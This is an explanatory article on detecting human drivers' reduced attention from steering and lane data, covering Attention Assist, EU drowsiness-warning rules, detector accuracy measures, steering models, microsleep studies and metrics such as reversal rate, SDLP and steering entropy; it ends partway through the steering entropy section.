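# Detecting reduced human attention from steering and other control inputs, and what such signals can show about an overseer

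## What does it mean to infer attention from control inputs?

Since 2009 Mercedes-Benz has sold cars with Attention Assist, a system that suggests when a driver should take a break, using a steering-angle sensor as its main input. According to *Mercedes-Benz Attention Assist* (2011), an assessment by the European car safety body Euro NCAP, alert drivers make small steering adjustments constantly and without thinking. Tired drivers hardly steer for a while, then make a sudden, exaggerated correction when their attention returns. The software weighs these events along with the time of day and the length of the journey. After a series of them, it lights up a coffee cup on the dashboard and sounds a tone.

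This is one example of inferring how attentive a person is from how they use a set of controls. The controls may be a wheel and pedals, a button in a train cab, or the keys someone uses to approve or reject a machine's decisions. Most of the research is about driving.

When the coffee cup appears on the display, the car has inferred reduced attention from measurements such as steering angle, speed and clock time, because no instrument on board measures attention itself. Mercedes-Benz's *International Coffee Day*, a press release for the system's tenth anniversary, mentions over 70 parameters, including speed, acceleration, pedal use, crosswind and bumps in the road. In the first few minutes of every trip, the software builds a profile of the driver, and it then compares incoming data with that profile. According to the Mercedes-Benz manual, the display shows the result as an "attention level",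 a circle with more segments for a more attentive driver. The inference can fail for ordinary reasons. Euro NCAP warns that in very high cross-winds the system may misclassify an alert driver's steering as that of a drowsy one.

### Indirect and direct measures

Attention has to be inferred, however good the sensor, because no instrument can measure it directly. *A Novel EEG-Based Assessment of Distraction in Simulated Driving* defines it as the set of cognitive mechanisms by which a person selects and filters stimuli and processes information in order to respond appropriately. In *Survey and Synthesis of State of the Art in Driver Monitoring*, Halin, Verly and Van Droogenbroeck (2021) likewise say that drowsiness and distraction have no precise definition and cannot be measured directly. Engineers therefore rely on indicators. A sensor acquires data, an algorithm extracts the value of an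 indicator, and another algorithm converts one or more such values into a level of the state. This last step is the weak one, because an indicator can change for reasons unrelated to the state. Heart rate, for instance, falls as people get drowsy, but it also changes sharply when a driver brakes to avoid a crash.

An indirect measure infers someone's state from how they use the controls or how the vehicle moves, while a direct measure is taken from the body, such as gaze direction, eyelid closure or brain activity recorded by electrodes. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021), which sets the rules for drowsiness warnings in new cars, also makes this distinction. It describes the warning systems as judging the driver "through indirect means" and counts brain recordings and eyelid closure among the methods that monitor a person directly.

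Eyelid closure is only an indirect sign of reduced attention, but there is decent evidence that it indicates more than a blocked view. Abe (2023), in *PERCLOS-based technologies for detecting drowsiness*, reviews research on PERCLOS, the share of time in which the eyelids cover most of the pupil, and reports that it tracks reduced vigilance even when the task is to respond to sounds, which doesn't require sight.

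Car makers had practical reasons to begin with indirect measures. Speed, steering angle and braking already travel over the car's internal data network, so a drowsiness warning needs little new hardware. *Driver drowsiness detection*, a product page from the supplier Bosch, advertises an algorithm that evaluates about 70 signals. Indirect measures also don't require filming the driver or attaching sensors to the body. Medical methods use electrodes stuck to the chest or scalp, which *Assessment of the Potential of Wrist-Worn Wearable Sensors for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (Kundinger, Sofra and Riener, 2020) describes as a major drawback. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, from the British transport research company TRL, identifies Volvo's Driver Alert as the first system of this kind, although Mercedes-Benz calls its own a world first. Driver Alert used a forward-facing camera to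 follow the car's position in its lane, while most later systems relied on steering.

European law now encourages the same approach. The Commission's rule has applied since July 2022 and requires the warning to work without biometric information, including facial recognition. In March 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted a proposal modelled on it, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks such rules. Some manufacturers have meanwhile added cameras that watch the driver's face. Mercedes-Benz Trucks' *Identify hazards, before they occur* describes a version of Attention Assist that uses an infrared camera instead of steering as its main input.

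### What "inattention" covers

*Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms* sets out a taxonomy by Regan and colleagues, who define driver inattention as "insufficient or no attention to activities critical for safe driving". This definition describes what is missing, and quite different states can produce the same lack of attention.

Drowsiness is a state between waking and sleep in which responses slow or fail. Halin and colleagues distinguish it from fatigue, the exhaustion that follows long effort. Rest relieves fatigue, but a drowsy person needs sleep, even if only a nap. Because the two states share most of their indicators, a car's monitoring system cannot easily distinguish them, and it may suggest a break to a driver who needs sleep.

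A driver can be distracted without being tired. In Regan's scheme, distraction is a diversion of attention toward a competing activity. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* makes the usual distinction between visual distraction, where the driver looks away from the road at something irrelevant to driving, and cognitive distraction, where the driver thinks about something other than driving. Reading a text message is a visual distraction, while working out a sum with eyes on the traffic is a cognitive one.

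Mind wandering is cognitive distraction that no outside task causes. *Automatic detection of mind wandering in a simulated driving task* describes it as "looking without seeing", meaning that the eyes rest on the right thing while the mind processes very little of it. People often don't notice it happening, so researchers depend on reports, either interrupting participants to ask or having them speak up when they catch themselves. The second method misses every episode that the person never notices.

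Another such state is complacency, which means trusting a machine enough to stop checking it properly. A complacent driver in a car that steers itself may be wide awake, facing forward and thinking about nothing in particular, but they check the car less often and less sceptically.

A detector tuned to one of these states can easily miss another. Attention Assist waits for a series of steering events, and a glance at a phone may end before one forms. PERCLOS rises when eyelids droop, but someone reading a phone has their eyes open, and Abe cautions that the measure alone may not be sensitive enough to inattention or distraction. Mind wandering is harder still to detect from steering. *Detecting and Quantifying Mind Wandering during Simulated Driving* points out that lane keeping is so well practised that it is more or less automatic. A driver may therefore keep steering sensibly while failing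 to notice a pedestrian.

A driver who weaves in the lane may also be wrongly judged drowsy. Sahayadhas, Sundaraj and Murugappan (2012), in *Detecting Driver Drowsiness Based on Sensors*, note that alcohol and other drugs also cause weaving.

Product names obscure these differences. The EU requires a "driver drowsiness and attention warning", but the test that a manufacturer must pass covers only drowsiness. Mercedes displays an "attention level", but in the trials that Euro NCAP describes, drivers rated their own drowsiness, with brain recordings in some cases. The systems may also detect distraction, but a full circle of segments on the Mercedes display doesn't prove that the driver is paying attention.

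### What detectors are judged against

To test whether a detector works, researchers need to know when the driver was actually drowsy. Nobody can observe that, so they pick a reference standard and treat it as the truth.

The simplest way to measure drivers' sleepiness is to ask them. The Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) runs from 1 ("extremely alert") to 9 (fighting sleep). In the EU test, drivers rate themselves about every five minutes once they begin to feel sleepy. Each rating covers the previous five minutes, and the car must warn at level 8 (sleepy, with some effort to stay awake). Sahayadhas and colleagues criticize such ratings because they miss sudden changes and because rating themselves makes drowsy people more alert.

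Other people can do the rating instead. Kundinger and colleagues filmed the faces of 30 participants during a 45-minute automated ride in a simulator, took one minute from every five, and shuffled the clips so that raters could not tell from the order how long the person had been riding. The EU rule accepts video ratings from at least three sleep experts who do not confer.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Halin and colleagues report that the largest bodily changes of drowsiness appear in EEG, but they also cite work by Hultman and colleagues in which blinks distinguished alert from drowsy drivers better than EEG did. PERCLOS is easier to collect, but studies measure it inconsistently. The standard definition counts an eye as closed when the lid is more than 80 per cent down, but Abe found that some studies use other cut-offs,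 some leave out fast blinks while others keep them, and sampling rates range from 2 to 120 images a second.

Finally, one can test whether the person responds. In the psychomotor vigilance test, the participant reacts to signals on a device, and the experimenter counts lapses, which are responses that are missing or far too slow. This comes closest to measuring what matters on a road. But the test interrupts whatever the person is doing, so it cannot run in the background of a real drive.

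These standards give conflicting results. In a 1998 experiment that Abe reviews, Dinges and colleagues kept ten adults awake for 42 hours and found that PERCLOS tracked lapses better than EEG did. When Jackson and colleagues deprived 22 people of a night's sleep, one eyelid-tracking device registered no change, while another registered an increase in the same people. Cai and colleagues tested drivers on a closed track after 29 hours without sleep. PERCLOS rose in the younger adults but did not change in those aged 50 to 65.

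Drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness match the car's movements well on average, but poorly for some individuals. Sahayadhas and colleagues cite an experiment by Ingre and colleagues with 20 drivers. The standard deviation of lateral position (SDLP), which measures how much a car weaves in its lane, rose from 0.19 metres at a rating of 1 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS) to 0.47 metres at a rating of 9. But some drivers who rated themselves 9 never exceeded 0.25 metres. We can't tell from the data whether these drivers were less impaired than they felt or were badly impaired but still held the lane.

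A detector's accuracy figure therefore always depends on the particular standard it is measured against and on the scoring rules. In the EU test, a warning counts as correct if the rating just before or just after it is 7 or higher, but the lack of a warning at level 7 does not count as a miss. If a driver rates 7, then 8, then 7 and the car gives no warning, the test counts this as correct and marks an outlier. If the last rating is 6 instead, the manufacturer discards the data as unreliable.

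### Counting hits and false alarms

As a made-up example, suppose a detector classifies each of 1,000 five-minute periods of driving as drowsy or not, and the driver is actually drowsy in 50 of them.

| | Driver drowsy | Driver alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 20 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 115 |
| No warning | 30 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 885 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

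Sensitivity is the share of drowsy periods that the detector flags, here 20 of 50, or 40 per cent. Specificity is the share of alert periods that it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90 per cent. The positive predictive value is the share of warnings that are correct, here 20 of 115, or about 17 per cent, so roughly five warnings in six would go to an alert driver.

That last figure depends heavily on how common drowsiness is. With 500 drowsy and 500 alert periods, the same detector would produce 200 correct warnings and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 80 per cent. An experiment that keeps people up all night may produce drowsiness about that often, but ordinary commuting is more like the case in the table, where drowsiness is rare. Accuracy, the share of periods classified correctly, is even less helpful for a rare state. The detector in the table is 87.5 per cent accurate,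 while one that never warned anybody would be 95 per cent accurate.

Most detectors compute a score and warn when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more drowsy periods but also causes more false alarms. To describe this trade-off, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold and report the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen drowsy period scores higher than a randomly chosen alert one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Because the AUC doesn't reflect how rare drowsiness is, a detector with a high AUC can still give mostly false warnings on the road.

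The EU rule relies mainly on sensitivity. One way to pass is to average above 40 per cent sensitivity across at least ten participants, or 35 per cent if the test takes place on an open road. The Commission justifies this modest threshold on the grounds that the measurement is indirect and the technology immature. It defines false positives and tells makers in general terms to minimise errors, but it sets no numerical limit on false alarms, even though a system that warned every driver all the time would score 100 per cent on sensitivity.

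### From operator to overseer

Everything so far assumes that the person is steering. The engineering body SAE International sorts cars into six levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A Level 0 car has no sustained automation. At Level 1 the car controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2, called partial automation, it controls both while the driver watches and stays ready to intervene. A Level 3 car lets the driver stop watching but may ask them to take over. A Level 4 car can bring itself to a safe state if nobody responds, but it drives itself only under limited conditions. A Level 5 car drives itself without those limits.

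Attention is especially hard to measure at Level 2. According to the chart in SAE Update's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2022), you are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering", and you must supervise constantly. In practice, the driver now oversees the car instead of operating it. The driver must still pay attention but no longer performs most of the actions that used to give evidence of it. Some Level 2 systems even allow hands-free driving (SAE Update, 2022).

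According to Halin and colleagues, an indirect measure such as speed can't be used to assess a driver when cruise control is regulating it, and each added assistance feature makes the car's movements a poorer guide to the driver. Volvo Cars' *Limitations of Driver Alert* warns that a tired driver who uses Pilot Assist, the company's steering and speed assistance, may get no warning, because fatigue then doesn't affect the driving. The Mercedes-Benz manual lists active steering assistance with potholes and strong side wind, apparently as conditions that restrict Attention Assist.

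Kundinger and colleagues point out that people get drowsy faster when they have less to do, so automated driving removes the steering signal when drowsiness is more likely. Participants in their automated ride were told to monitor the road and be ready to take over, but no take-over request came. Because they did not steer for 45 minutes, the researchers had to judge their drowsiness from video of their faces.

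## Why does a lapse of attention change how a person steers?

Attention Assist reacts when a driver barely moves the steering wheel and then makes a sudden correction. This pattern results from how people keep a car in its lane.

A car drifts if nobody corrects it, even on a straight road. Bumps, crosswinds and the driver's own small steering errors push it off course. The driver sees that the car is pointing a little to one side, or has moved too close to a line, and turns the wheel, then looks again to see if that worked. Engineers call this a feedback loop, because the result of each action determines the next one.

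Drivers tolerate some drift from the exact centre of the lane. *Steering Entropy Revisited* (Boer, Rakauskas and colleagues, 2005) describes lane keeping as control of the time to line crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of the lane on its present course. Each driver accepts a range of times and corrects when the car leaves that range. The range shifts with circumstances. A driver may let the car wander because they aren't looking, or because the road is wide and empty and they see no reason to correct it.

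### What happens when the driver stops looking

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and points 0.5 degrees to the right of the road's direction. It moves sideways at 30 × sin(0.5°), or about 0.26 m/s. If the car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane, it has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so it reaches the line in about 3.2 seconds. A lorry 2.5 metres wide would reach the line in about 1.9 seconds.

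An attentive driver notices a drift within a second or so and straightens the car after it has moved perhaps 25 centimetres sideways. A driver who reads a phone for two seconds makes no correction in that time, and the car drifts half a metre. They look up about 1.2 seconds before it would cross the line. Straightening the car would now leave it running close to the edge of the lane, so they have to stop the drift, steer back towards the middle and straighten up again. Boer and colleagues describe this kind of recovery as a quick, jerky correction followed by a slower movement that lasts much longer.

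The example is mild because the heading error stays at 0.5 degrees. If the driver has left the wheel slightly off-centre, the error grows. A car that starts parallel to the lane and turns by only 0.2 degrees per second crosses the line after about 4 seconds. By then it points 0.8 degrees off course and is moving sideways at 0.42 m/s.

A driver can also drop out of the control loop with their eyes on the road if drowsiness slows their responses. *Steering Wheel Behavior Based Estimation of Fatigue*, by Krajewski, Sommer and colleagues, lists slow drifting and zigzagging among the effects of fatigue, besides the sudden corrections and periods of little steering that Attention Assist checks for.

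### Steering as a series of separate corrections

Most early mathematical models treated the driver as a machine that adjusts the wheel continuously, in proportion to the error. Markkula, Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Sustained sensorimotor control as intermittent decisions about prediction errors*, propose that people steer in separate steps. Their model works like this:

1. The driver perceives an error, meaning a need to steer.
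2. The brain subtracts the error that it already expects to see. After a correction the car takes a moment to respond, so some error should remain for a while, and the driver has no reason to correct it twice. What is left after the subtraction is the prediction error.
3. The prediction error adds up over time, along with some random noise. In symbols, dA/dt = kε + noise, where A is the accumulated total, ε is the prediction error and k sets how quickly it counts.
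4. When A reaches a threshold, the driver turns the wheel in one smooth step of about 0.4 seconds. The size of the step is proportional to the prediction error at that moment. A then returns to zero.

To test these ideas, Markkula and colleagues used four 30-second recordings from each of 15 ordinary drivers on a straight simulated road, with no other task and no car ahead. The wheel angle didn't change in 91.1 per cent of the time steps, although the equipment recorded angles only to the nearest 0.1 degrees and would have missed smaller movements. The researchers could reconstruct the steering from about 1.1 separate adjustments per second. For a typical recording, the reconstruction stayed within 0.23 degrees of the real wheel angle 99 per cent of the time.

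An attentive driver on a straight road keeps the wheel still most of the time, so detecting a lapse of attention depends on how long each pause in steering lasts and what follows it.

In the accumulation model, a smaller error takes longer to reach the threshold, so a long pause should end in a small correction. The researchers found this pattern for pauses of more than half a second. When a driver is paying attention, a long pause usually means that little was wrong. The researchers also compared their model with one in which drivers act as soon as the error passes a fixed limit. The accumulation model matched the timing and size of the corrections better, with a misfit score of 451 against 593, but the researchers call this support tentative.

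A lapse should produce a long pause in steering and then a large correction. This is an inference from Markkula and colleagues' model, in which perceived error adds to a running total that triggers a correction when it reaches a threshold. They did not test distracted drivers. The inference also needs an assumption about what the brain does without fresh information, and the simplest is that it adds no new error to the total while the driver looks away. Random noise might still trigger a correction, but a tiny one, because the size depends on the perceived error. Once the driver looks back, they perceive all the error that built up in the meantime, so the total quickly reaches the threshold and a large correction follows almost immediately.

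A large correction after a lapse will probably be followed by others. The model assumes that people make large movements less accurately than small ones, and in the best fit the typical inaccuracy was 80 per cent of the size of the movement. A large correction therefore tends to miss by a lot, creating a new error that soon leads to another correction. A driver who checks the road less often should alternate between periods of little steering and bursts of corrections.

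A smaller k is the natural way to model a drowsy driver whose eyes are open. Without noise, halving k doubles the time a given error takes to trigger a response. Markkula and colleagues cite work on how arousal affects this kind of accumulation, but they did not test this effect in steering.

How large should the late correction be? That depends on what kind of error has built up. The model takes its measure of error from earlier work by Salvucci and Gray, in which the driver watches one point on the road just ahead and another further off. With the weights that Markkula and colleagues chose as typical of their drivers, the size of a correction in degrees of wheel angle is:

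0.02 × (angle to the near point) + 0.2 × (rate of change of that angle) + 1.6 × (rate of change of the angle to the far point)

The near point is a quarter of a second ahead and the far point two seconds ahead. If both are in the middle of the lane, the car drifting at a steady 0.5 degrees needs a correction of about 0.8 degrees at the start and only 0.9 degrees at the line. For the car that keeps turning by 0.2 degrees per second, the correction grows from 0.7 degrees after one second to 1.8 degrees at the line. On these numbers, a late correction is large mainly when the car's heading has got worse, so a driver who looks away during a steady drift might return with a correction that looks almost ordinary.

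The weights come from routine driving, though, so they may understate how sharply someone reacts on seeing the line about to pass under the wheels. Boer and colleagues did record drivers who had to look away. Twelve people drove a simulator with and without in-vehicle tasks, and steering variance rose during the tasks for nearly all of them.

Markkula and colleagues found that even drivers with no other task sometimes make a large steering correction after a long pause. The drivers may have been inattentive at those moments, or noise may have delayed an ordinary correction. One such event is therefore weak evidence of a lapse, which is a good reason to design a detector to wait for several.

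### Microsleeps in tracking tasks

In a microsleep, the steering loop stops completely. *Losing the struggle to stay awake* (Poudel, Innes and colleagues, 2012) defines microsleeps as episodes of 0.5 to 15 seconds in which a person doesn't respond at all and their eyes slowly close. Researchers study them with tracking tasks, where a participant continuously steers a marker to follow a moving target. *Lapses of Responsiveness* (Jones, Poudel and colleagues, 2010) explains why. If the participant only has to respond to separate signals, commonly 2 to 10 seconds apart, a whole lapse can fall between two signals and go undetected. Even if the lapse is detected, the experimenter can't tell exactly when it began or ended.

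*Frequent lapses of responsiveness during an extended visuomotor tracking task* (Peiris, Jones and colleagues, 2006) describes the experiment closest to driving. Fifteen healthy men aged 18 to 36 each did two one-hour afternoon sessions, at least a week apart, after sleeping 7.8 hours on average the night before. They turned a steering wheel to keep an arrow on a target that wandered from side to side as it scrolled down a screen, and they could see the next eight seconds of the target's path.

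The researchers searched the recordings for "flat spots", stretches of at least 1.5 seconds in which the arrow stayed almost still while the target moved. One of them also rated video of the men's faces without seeing how well they were tracking. Either a flat spot or visible sleep on the video counted as a lapse, but a definite microsleep required both at the same time.

Fourteen of the 15 men had at least one lapse. The men averaged 39.3 lapses an hour, with a range from none to 141.5. Eight had definite microsleeps, the first coming after 22 minutes on average. The typical lapse lasted 3.4 seconds, slightly longer than the car in the example above takes to reach the line.

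Flat spots became more frequent as the men looked sleepier. They occurred 0.8 times per hour that the rater judged alert, 67 times per hour of deep drowsiness and 179 times per hour of apparent sleep. But a system that looked only for flat spots would have missed more than half of the microsleeps. The video showed about 35 microsleeps an hour, and 19 of them came without a flat spot. In many of these, the arrow kept moving but slid slowly away from the target, so the size of the tracking error matters as well as flat spots.

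The steering also had about five flat spots an hour with no sign of sleep on the video. Peiris and colleagues could not determine whether these were shallow microsleeps or lapses of attention in awake participants, and the two looked the same in the steering.

Poudel and colleagues ran a similar task with a joystick. Twenty people followed a target in two dimensions for 50 minutes while lying in a brain scanner, and most had more than 35 microsleeps. Buckley (2016) combines this experiment with the one by Peiris and colleagues and reports that 53 to 80 per cent of participants had microsleeps, at average rates of 29 to 79 an hour. The lower figures match the eight men with definite microsleeps in the experiment by Peiris and colleagues, so the higher ones presumably come from the scanner experiment.

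Such rates are unlikely on the road. Peiris and colleagues deliberately made sleep easy, with a warm, quiet, dim room in the hours after lunch, and they write that real driving is more stimulating and has far worse consequences. But the form of the failure does carry over to driving. A person who had been making continual corrections stops making them, or makes movements unrelated to the target.

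### When a motionless wheel means something

Peiris and colleagues had to leave some flat stretches out of their count because good tracking can also produce a flat trace. Whenever the target reached a turning point, it stood nearly still for a moment, and a participant could follow it perfectly without moving the wheel.

*Circadian regulation of human cortical excitability*, which used a trackball task to monitor alertness, uses the same restriction in its definition of a lapse. The participant has to keep a randomly moving cursor on a target. More than half a second without a trackball movement counts as a lapse only if the cursor has also left a box around the target. While the cursor is still inside the box, the participant may have nothing to correct.

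Control inputs therefore carry information about attention only while the task keeps producing errors that the person must correct, and how much they carry depends on how often those errors occur. Suppose corrections are needed at random, 1.1 times per second on average, as in the simulated lane keeping. A lapse of 3.4 seconds then has about a 98 per cent chance of including at least one missed correction. If corrections are needed only once a minute on average, the chance is about 5 per cent, so nearly every lapse of that length leaves no sign in the control inputs.

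That rate depends on the task as well as the person. Markkula and colleagues also recorded eight professional test drivers circling on packed snow as fast as they could without losing control. They made about 2.0 adjustments per second, nearly twice as many as the ordinary drivers on the straight road, and their steering wheels were still for 45.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.1 per cent for the ordinary drivers. *Awareness during drowsiness* (Makeig, Jung and Sejnowski, 2000) reports a similar rate for a trackball task, about two corrective movements per second when participants were doing well. The lower rate on the straight road doesn't show that those drivers were less attentive, because they had less to correct. A driver on a smooth, sheltered motorway likewise has less to correct than one in a crosswind.

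The errors also have to be ones the person can't anticipate. Some of Peiris's participants deliberately shut their eyes for a few seconds to rest them, and their tracking did not suffer because they had seen the next stretch of the target's path and could steer it from memory. A driver who knows the road could presumably do the same until an unexpected gust of wind pushed the car off course.

Even when a driver has a steady supply of steering errors to correct, the corrections show only attention to those errors. A driver whose mind is wandering may correct every small drift and still miss a pedestrian. If the car's own steering system corrects the drift, the driver has nothing to correct, so a motionless wheel is consistent with both close supervision and sleep.

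## How are the steering measures calculated?

A lapse of attention should show up as a pause in steering followed by a large correction. To look for this pattern in hours of driving, researchers reduce the recording to a few numbers per minute. They calculate these numbers from the angle of the steering wheel, which a sensor in the steering column measures many times a second, and the car's position in its lane, which a camera measures by tracking the lane markings.

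The wheel angle records what the driver did, while the lane position records how the car responded. *Drowsiness Monitoring by Steering and Lane Data Based Features* (Friedrichs and Yang) describes lane position as a smoothed result of the steering and the condition of the road. *A Steering Wheel Reversal Rate Metric* (Markkula and Engström, 2006) reports that the wheel angle is cheaper to record but harder to interpret. Extra wheel movement can come from a driver who is weaving or one who is holding the lane unusually well.

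The zero point of the wheel needs checking. Green, in *Why Driving Performance Measures Are Sometimes Not Accurate*, describes older simulators that calculated the straight-ahead position after the experimenter turned the wheel fully to each side. If the experimenter didn't turn it all the way, every later angle could be wrong by several degrees. On real roads, drivers may also hold the wheel slightly off-centre because the surface slopes. Either kind of constant offset has no effect on measures that use only changes in angle.

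### Small steering movements

The simplest measure is the number of small steering corrections per minute. The analyst counts wheel movements within a chosen range, commonly 0.5 to 5 degrees. The lower limit excludes vibration and sensor noise, and the upper limit excludes most lane changes and bends. Researchers read a low rate as a sign of drowsiness.

The count depends heavily on the limits. If a driver makes 30 movements of 0.4 degrees and 10 of 0.8 degrees in a minute, the count is 10 with a lower limit of 0.5 degrees and 40 with a lower limit of 0.3 degrees. Friedrichs and Yang, who used Mercedes-Benz recordings of 204 real drives, include a rate of small adjustments among their measures but give no limits for it.

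They also use several related measures. One is how often the driver holds the wheel within half a degree for longer than a set time. Another is the ratio of large corrections to small ones, which they expect to rise as vigilance falls. A third counts pauses in steering that end in a sudden correction, the pattern Attention Assist is designed to detect.

Daza, Bergasa and colleagues (2014), in *Fusion of Optimized Indicators from Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, calculate the share of readings in which the steering wheel turns faster than a threshold speed in either direction. They took a threshold of 125 degrees per second from earlier work, then used an algorithm to search for the value that best separated drowsy from alert driving in their simulator. The search gave 13 degrees per second.

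In Markkula and colleagues' steering model, a correction lasts 0.4 seconds. A correction of that length would have to turn the wheel 50 degrees to average 125 degrees per second, but only about 5 degrees to average 13. With the older threshold of 125, the measure would stay at or near zero during ordinary lane keeping, however drowsy the driver was.

### Steering reversal rate

The steering reversal rate is the number of times per minute that the wheel changes direction by more than a set angle, the gap size. That sounds simple enough, but a wheel often pauses or wobbles halfway through a turn, so the definition has to settle what counts as one movement. Markkula and Engström do this with an algorithm:

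1. Smooth the wheel angle with a low-pass filter, which removes movements faster than a chosen frequency.
2. Find every point at which the wheel is still or changes direction.
3. Begin at the earliest of these points and go through the later ones in order. If a point is higher than the starting point by at least the gap size, count a reversal and start again from there. If a point is lower than the starting point, start again from there without counting anything.
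4. Turn the signal upside down and repeat step 3, which counts the movements in the other direction.
5. Add the two counts and divide by the length of the recording in minutes.

Suppose that in ten seconds the wheel stops or turns back at 0, 1.5, 0.9, 2.5, −0.5 and 0.2 degrees. With a gap size of 2 degrees, the rise from 0 to 2.5 counts as one reversal despite the dip to 0.9 on the way. The fall from 2.5 to −0.5 counts as another, and the last movement is too small to count. Two reversals in ten seconds make 12 a minute. With a gap size of 0.5 degrees, all five movements count, and the rate is 30 a minute.

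Markkula and Engström tried gap sizes from 0.1 to 10 degrees and filter frequencies from 0.6 to 10 Hz (cycles per second) on recordings from two simulators and a real motorway. They recommend a gap size of 3 degrees and a 0.6 Hz filter for detecting the effect of looking away from the road, because drivers who look back at the road tend to make corrections of 2 to 6 degrees. For a purely mental task, they recommend 0.1 degrees and 2 Hz, because the extra corrections are tiny. Their sensor could not detect changes smaller than 0.1 degrees, so the best gap size for mental tasks might be even lower.

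These settings don't always suit other vehicles or roads. The best gap size for visual tasks ranged from about 2 to 5 degrees, depending partly on how the vehicle or simulator steered, and could be higher in bends. A large gap size also leaves few events to count, which is a problem when the task under study lasts only a few seconds.

A high rate is ambiguous too. In a 1980 review, Macdonald and Hoffmann noted that researchers generally expected the rate to rise as driving became more demanding, but several studies had found that it fell. They argued that the direction of the change depends on how difficult the task is relative to the driver's ability to cope. With a small gap size, drowsiness should lower the rate and a mental task should raise it, so a drowsy driver who is talking on the phone might have a normal rate.

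According to Markkula, in *Steering wheel reversal rate metric implementation*, SAE standardized the calculation of steering wheel reversal rate in 2015, along with the computer code. The current edition of the standard, SAE International's *Operational Definitions of Driving Performance Measures and Statistics* (2023), also covers many other driving measures. SAE wrote the standard because researchers named and defined their measures inconsistently, which made studies hard to compare.

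### SDLP and other lane measures

SDLP, the measure of weaving, is the standard deviation of the car's position across its lane. For n readings, x₁ to xₙ, with average x̄:

SDLP = √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1) ]

Suppose five readings of a car's position, in metres to the right of the lane's centre, are −0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Their average is zero and their squares add up to 0.18, so the standard deviation of lane position (SDLP) is √(0.18 / 4), or about 0.21 metres. Green gives 0.2 metres as a typical value. Researchers usually interpret a high SDLP as poor control of the car, whether from drowsiness or looking away.

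A driver who kept 0.4 metres further to the right throughout would have the same SDLP. Some researchers therefore measure the distance from the centre of the lane instead of from the driver's average position. Friedrichs and Yang tried this and got worse results, even though they had noticed sleepy drivers moving towards the right-hand edge, away from overtaking traffic.

The main choice in calculating SDLP is which stretches of road to include. Analysts must exclude lane changes, because the car's measured position jumps when it crosses into the next lane. Bends are harder to deal with. Drivers cut corners on purpose, and Green points out that this raises the SDLP even when the car goes exactly where the driver intends. Suppose a driver has an SDLP of 0.15 metres around their chosen line, but spends half the time on bends where that line is 0.4 metres closer to the same edge of the lane.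 The SDLP for the whole drive is then √(0.15² + 0.2²), or 0.25 metres, which is two-thirds higher than the straight-road value.

Errors in locating the lane have a similar effect. Green describes painted lines whose distance from the edge of the concrete varies by several centimetres, and lane cameras that detect cracks, strips of tar or trickles of water as markings. Some simulators build bends out of short straight pieces. For a bend with a radius of 200 metres and pieces 10 metres long, the geometry gives an error of up to about 0.06 metres, half the 0.125 metres Green reports. This is large next to a typical SDLP of 0.2 metres.

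For a steady drift, time to line crossing is the distance to the edge of the lane divided by the car's sideways speed. The drifting car in the earlier example had 0.85 metres to spare and moved sideways at 0.26 m/s, which gives a little over 3 seconds. Some researchers also include sideways acceleration. If the same car is accelerating towards the line at 0.1 m/s², the time drops to about 2.3 seconds, so two studies can report different values for identical driving. When the car isn't moving sideways, the time is infinite, so the analyst has to cap it. Daza and colleagues turn the result into a score by counting readings below 5 seconds. A high score means the car was often close to leaving the lane on its current course.

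Another measure is the share of time the car spends over the lane line, but drivers differ widely in how often they cross it. In Friedrichs and Yang's study, some drivers almost never left the lane, while others did so more than 50 times an hour. Daza and colleagues illustrate their measure with a driver who never touched the real lines, drowsy or alert, so they moved the lines inwards in the calculation until they could see a difference between the two states.

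### Steering entropy

Nakayama, Futami and colleagues (1999), in *Development of a Steering Entropy Method for Evaluating Driver Workload*, wanted to measure how much other activities burden a driver. They observed that people steer less continuously when they do something else at the same time. Steering entropy quantifies this change by measuring how well the next wheel angle can be predicted from the last few, since sudden corrections are harder to predict than smooth steering.

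The 1999 method predicts each reading from the three before it. It starts with the latest reading, adds the latest change, and adds half of the difference between the latest change and the one before. If s(n) is the wheel angle at reading n, the forecast works out as

forecast = 2.5 s(n−1) − 2 s(n−2) + 0.5 s(n−3)

and the prediction error, the actual angle minus the forecast, is

e(n) = s(n) − 2.5 s(n−1) + 2 s(n−2) − 0.5 s(n−3)

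If the last three readings were 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 degrees, the wheel has been turning by 0.2 degrees per reading. The forecast is 3.5 − 2.4 + 0.5 = 1.6 degrees. If the driver jerks the wheel to 3.0 degrees instead, the error is 1.4 degrees.

Whether 1.4 degrees is a large error depends on the driver, so the method first records a baseline in which the person only drives. In their 2005 revision, Boer and colleagues sort the baseline errors into 14 bins. Six bins of equal width lie on each side of zero, and an open-ended bin at each end collects everything larger. The width is the error size that a share of 1 − 2 × alpha of the baseline errors fall below, where alpha is a setting the analyst chooses. With alpha at 0.2, that share is 60 per cent.

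The next step is to calculate each bin's probability, which is the share of baseline errors that fall into it. Every error in a later drive scores the negative base-2 logarithm of its bin's baseline probability, in bits. An error in a bin with a probability of 0.30 is common for that driver and scores 1.7 bits, while one in a bin with a probability of 0.01 scores 6.6 bits. For bins that were empty or nearly empty in the baseline, Boer and colleagues set the probability to 0.001, which scores 10 bits, because an empty bin would otherwise give an infinite score.

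The steering entropy of a drive is the average score of its errors:

H = −Σ P(k) log₂ B(k)

B(k) is the baseline probability of bin k, and P(k) is the share of errors in that bin during the drive under study. The table shows an example for a made-up driver, using bins 0.4 degrees wide.

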